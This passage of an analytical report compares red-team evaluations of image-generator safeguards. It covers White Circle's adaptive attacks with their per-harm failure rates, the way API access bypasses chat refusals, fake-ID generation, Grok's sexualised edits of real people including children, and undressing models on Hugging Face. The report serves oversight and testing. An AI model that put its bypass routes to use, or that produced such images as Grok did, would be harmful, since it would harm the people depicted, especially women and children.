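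An adaptive test, unlike OpenAI's fixed prompts, also measures how much an attacker can learn from the product's mistakes. While Kharlapenko and colleagues were still searching for weaknesses, 1.5% of their prompts worked on GPT-Image-2 and 5.2% worked on DALL·E 3. When they went back to the approaches that had worked best, the rates rose to 3.3% and 13.3%. A product can therefore improve on its developer's fixed prompts while becoming easier for a persistent attacker to get past.

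The scoring rule explains some of the remaining gap. Counted per picture, Flare's failure rate in White Circle's test would be 2.7%, which is about two and a half times OpenAI's figure rather than seven and a half times. OpenAI's percentages suggest that it used 193 sexual prompts and that Flare failed on two. With so few failures, OpenAI's result is still compatible with a true rate of 2.7%.

The results still differ, since White Circle's rate went up and OpenAI's went down, but OpenAI's test was too small to rule out a rise. If Images 2.0 had failed on four of the 193 prompts and Flare on eight, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

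White Circle's use of the API may also have affected its results, because prompts sent straight to the generator bypass the chat model's refusals. Neither company has published a test that runs the same prompts through both products, so the size of this effect is unknown.

White Circle would benefit if people worried more about image safeguards. Its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent evaluations, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), and companies like his could sell them. OpenAI has the opposite interest. In White Circle's favour, its researchers used human checks that lowered their own success rates by more than a third. The company also plans to publish its code so that developers can repeat the tests.

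Neither test estimates how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures. In its September study, White Circle sent 4,000 image requests to each of the main models, and most were unsuccessful. A provider that monitors accounts should be able to notice this pattern, so the results probably overstate what one person could do before losing access. However, the attack did not need an expensive model, and a person could spread the requests over several accounts.

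### Other harms and unreliable graders

Nudity is one of the easier harms to define, and developers have had years to build filters for it. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four other harms:

| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hateful or dehumanising pictures | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
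| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 did better on nudity than on any other harm, so a buyer who looked only at that result would overestimate its safeguards. A newer model also isn't necessarily safer on every harm. DALL·E 3 did very well on self-injury, while the newer Nano Banana 2 failed almost half the time.

Except for the nudity results and DALL·E 3's self-injury result, these figures are estimates. The researchers multiplied the AI grader's rate by the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed in a sample. This reduced the rate for violence on Nano Banana 2 from 54.9% to 20.9%. People also agreed with one another less about these harms than about nudity, with a kappa between 0.24 and 0.38 on DALL·E 3's pictures.

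OpenAI's figures put the harms in a different order. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 2.07% of OpenAI's sexual prompts and 0.36% of its hate prompts. White Circle's attack may have found weaknesses that OpenAI's prompts missed. The two companies may also disagree about what makes a picture hateful, which is harder to judge than whether it shows nudity.

The choice of grader can turn a weak attack into an alarming headline. One earlier attack appeared to work on 55 of 75 prompts when its own grader scored the pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the same run with their stricter criteria and were left with five. They also tested graders that earlier studies had used:

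- NudeNet, a nudity detector, found only 5% to 24% of the violations that people had confirmed, depending on the image generator.
- InternVL2, a general vision model, found 79% to 95% of them, but only 19% to 35% of the pictures it flagged were real violations.

A tester who relied on NudeNet would miss most failures, and one who relied on InternVL2 would report several false failures for each real one. This is a good reason to ignore outside results that come without any human checking, regardless of which company was tested.

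Academic tests can also give very different numbers. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 4.5 a safe rate of 40% on T2ISafety, a set of test prompts for image generators. Nano Banana Pro therefore failed on nearly half the prompts, but this failure rate can't be compared with Nano Banana 2's 9.5% for nudity because the model, the prompts and the scoring all differ.

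### Fake identity cards in the app and through the API

AI or Not, which sells software for detecting AI-generated content, compared chat products with APIs more directly. It asked 16 image generators for passports, driving licences and national identity cards. Its *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that 69 of 75 attempts produced a fake document.

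The title is misleading because 92% is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of models. The figure also counts documents "of some quality", including bad ones. Only five models produced cards that the company thought could deceive a person checking them. Most image products would presumably refuse to make a usable fake passport, but an obviously invented card might be a harmless prop for a school play.

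In their consumer apps, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and another generator, Recraft v4, refused to make identity cards for children, but they fulfilled the same requests through their APIs. AI or Not concludes that the moderation is in the wrong place.

This fits the idea that White Circle's use of the API made OpenAI's safeguards look weaker than they are in ChatGPT. But the 75 attempts were spread across 16 models and two ways of using each product. That is fewer than five attempts per model on average, too few to measure the difference. Identity cards and nude pictures are also different kinds of harm, so a check that failed on one may work on the other.

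Google's Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra, as well as Grok, produced realistic identity cards for children even in their consumer products, so adding a chat interface to them evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

### Grok and photographs of real people

The failures of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, affected many real people, whereas White Circle's study did not document any victims. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photograph of someone with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture publicly in reply. Most of the requests targeted women and girls.

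Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes pictures Grok generated of children undressed, in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm. She argues that its developer had removed the necessary safeguards or never built them. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

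Several layers could have stopped these edits. The request stated what the user wanted, unlike Mindgard's innocent-looking prompt for ChatGPT. The photograph showed a real person, and the result was visible in the finished picture. A rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs would have blocked many of the requests without advanced judgement about intent.

The company's first public response concentrated on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Changes to the product followed:

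| Change | Weakness |
|---|---|
| In January, xAI limited image generation to paying users | A paying user could still make the same request |
| The standalone Grok service blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis | It may also block people who want to edit their own beach photographs |
| The standalone service later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic pictures | It doesn't protect people in other countries |
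| Companion chatbots, including one called Ani, stopped having sexually explicit conversations with UK users | The restriction applies to conversations, not pictures |

Only the block on revealing clothes directly addresses edits like those in the scandal. Charging for access may discourage casual misuse and make users easier to identify, but the company also earns money from anyone who continues to misuse the product.

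Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and not a count of confirmed illegal images, so the true number could be lower or higher. Even if the estimate were several times too high, Grok would still have generated thousands of these images.

Later tests give only indirect evidence about whether the repairs worked. Axios tried Mindgard's prompt and AI or Not ran a test of identity cards, but neither repeated the original requests to undress someone in a photograph. A proper retest would send the same plain requests many times with photographs of consenting adults, both on X and in the standalone app, and from more than one country.

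### Where the Grok investigations stand

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It published its latest update in October (Ofcom, 2026).

Ofcom had gathered its evidence by then but had not decided whether X broke the law. It is considering how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided what to remove. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed to comply with the law, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

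Ofcom's investigation covers X, where people shared the pictures, but not the creation of illegal pictures in the standalone Grok service. Ofcom says it can't investigate that because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. The restrictions on the standalone service came after discussions with Ofcom, so the regulator had some influence even without clear legal power.

During the investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some pornographic material on X remained available to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. After X changed its service, Ofcom dropped that issue from the investigation while continuing to monitor the age checks.

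The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026. According to Vergnolle, X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed its new ban on AI tools that undress people, when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. Stronger enforcement would help, and a company that can leave its own chatbot out of a risk report has too much control over the process. But the Act regulates platforms, while the new ban applies to the providers of AI systems, so the ban could cover a standalone generator whose pictures never appear on X.

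### Undressing people with downloadable models

Even if the large companies improve their safeguards, people who want these pictures can use other tools. In July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that seven of them produced a topless version of a person after one plain request.

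The researchers did not disguise the request. They used a single prompt, so the results don't show how often each model would comply, but a safeguard that fails on a direct request is unlikely to stop anyone who tries harder.

AI Forensics also set up editing pages on Hugging Face that looked usable but never produced a picture. The pages received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests, were attempts to undress someone. Almost all of these targeted women, and nearly 7% involved children.

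These percentages describe people who found a free editing page on one site, so they don't represent ChatGPT or Gemini users. Someone who got no picture may also have repeated the request. Still, the experiment measured what people wanted from a tool without creating pictures of new victims, which few tests do.

AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and scan outputs across its site, because developers who upload models there can choose whether to add safeguards and often don't. This would protect people from the editing pages Hugging Face runs, but not from someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

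### What image tests can't tell us about video and voice

White Circle, AI or Not and AI Forensics all tested still pictures. The failure rates they found don't automatically apply to video generators, because a video can mislead people even if each frame is acceptable. For example, a clip might show a newsreader at a desk falsely announcing that a polling station has closed. An image check would detect only an ordinary newsreader, and a transcript check would need information showing that the announcement was false.

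Guard models did much worse on video than on still images in *Omni-UBench*. The test used existing clips, so it doesn't measure how often a video product would generate harmful ones.

Upload limits like those on Sora 2 can't catch a clip of a real person that a user requests in words alone. A useful test would therefore include both uploaded photographs of consenting people and written requests for public figures. It would also need a large enough sample, because if a tester asked for 20 false news clips and got 10, the true rate of producing them could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

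Voice products need different tests depending on their purpose. A classifier that allows only approved voices, like GPT-4o's, suits a chatbot, but it would block every customer of a voice-cloning service. That service's main safeguard has to be a check that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned.

To test that check, volunteers could let other people try to clone their voices from old recordings. The tester would record how often the service demanded fresh proof of consent and how often someone could fake it. The tester would also count the convincing copies, but a poor copy from a service that never asks for consent would indicate weak technology rather than a good safeguard.

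### Testing safeguards against child abuse images

The law makes it especially difficult to test one of the most important image safeguards, which blocks indecent images of children. In Britain, making such an image is a crime, even if it comes from an AI model and shows no real child. A tester who got a model to produce one would therefore commit a crime, and keeping the image for a colleague to grade could be another offence.

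Researchers can use a harmless substitute. To test whether removing children from training data limits what a model can produce, one group tried to generate pictures of children wearing glasses. This is lawful and can show whether a model can still combine two things that its developer tried to keep apart. But a product's filters aren't meant to block pictures of children wearing glasses, so the substitute can't test all the safeguards.

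White Circle limited its main comparison to nude women, so its results don't establish that the checks it tested are stricter when the person is a child. The danger is greatest for pictures of teenagers, because a check that misjudges age by a few years could treat illegal material as adult nudity.

To reduce this problem, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce abuse images. Requiring authorisation is sensible because a general exemption for "testing" would give criminals an excuse. But it would still prevent most of the people who find weaknesses in AI products, including independent researchers and journalists, from checking for this one.

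Better tests are urgently needed. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. That was about 40% more than in all of 2025, and almost three times the monthly rate. Some of the increase may come from better searching. The foundation wants developers to build safeguards into image generators and test them thoroughly before release.

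Even with legal permission, the results would probably stay confidential. But testers could still publish the number of attempts, the failure rate and the time the developer took to fix each weakness, without showing the pictures or describing how they got them. Those figures would let outsiders compare products without helping anyone misuse them.

### How much weight each result deserves

| Evidence | Who produced it | Product and number of attempts | Repetition | Weight |
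|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, older models | White Circle, which sells AI security | APIs; about 500 prompts per model in the final stage | Three pictures per prompt, with human checks | Good evidence of weaknesses; moderate evidence of their size |
| Nudity, newer models | White Circle | One new model each from OpenAI and Google; number of attempts unclear | A retest by the same team | Moderate evidence that the newer models are worse |
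| Fake identity cards | AI or Not, which sells AI detection | Apps and APIs; 75 attempts on 16 models | Too few attempts to compare models reliably | Good evidence that failures occur; weak evidence of rates |
| Undressing on Hugging Face | AI Forensics, a non-profit | Nine models; one plain prompt | The same prompt on every model | Good evidence that basic safeguards were missing |
| Grok's edits | Users, campaigners and regulators | Public use on X | Many users over several weeks | Very strong evidence of failure; uncertain evidence of scale |

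Grok provides the strongest evidence of harm because people caused it in ordinary use, without unusual attacks. But public failures are a poor way to compare companies. A product may avoid scandal because its safeguards work, because few people use it or because its users keep the pictures private. According to Infobae, a Google study published in July found that people often share such pictures in direct messages or keep them in private cloud storage, where others are unlikely to discover them.

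Of the tests above, White Circle's study gives the best measurements because it reports its scoring rule, uses many prompts and checks the grader against human judgments. Its comparison of old and new models deserves less confidence until the company publishes the same details for the retest. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, who led the study, told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring these weaknesses.

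A useful next step would be for a university or public institute to run White Circle's code on ChatGPT and OpenAI's API in the same week. It should use the same prompts and number of pictures for both, have outside reviewers judge the results, and include harmless requests to find out how many the safeguards block. If ChatGPT did much better than the API, OpenAI could reduce the gap by giving API customers more of the protection it already uses in ChatGPT.
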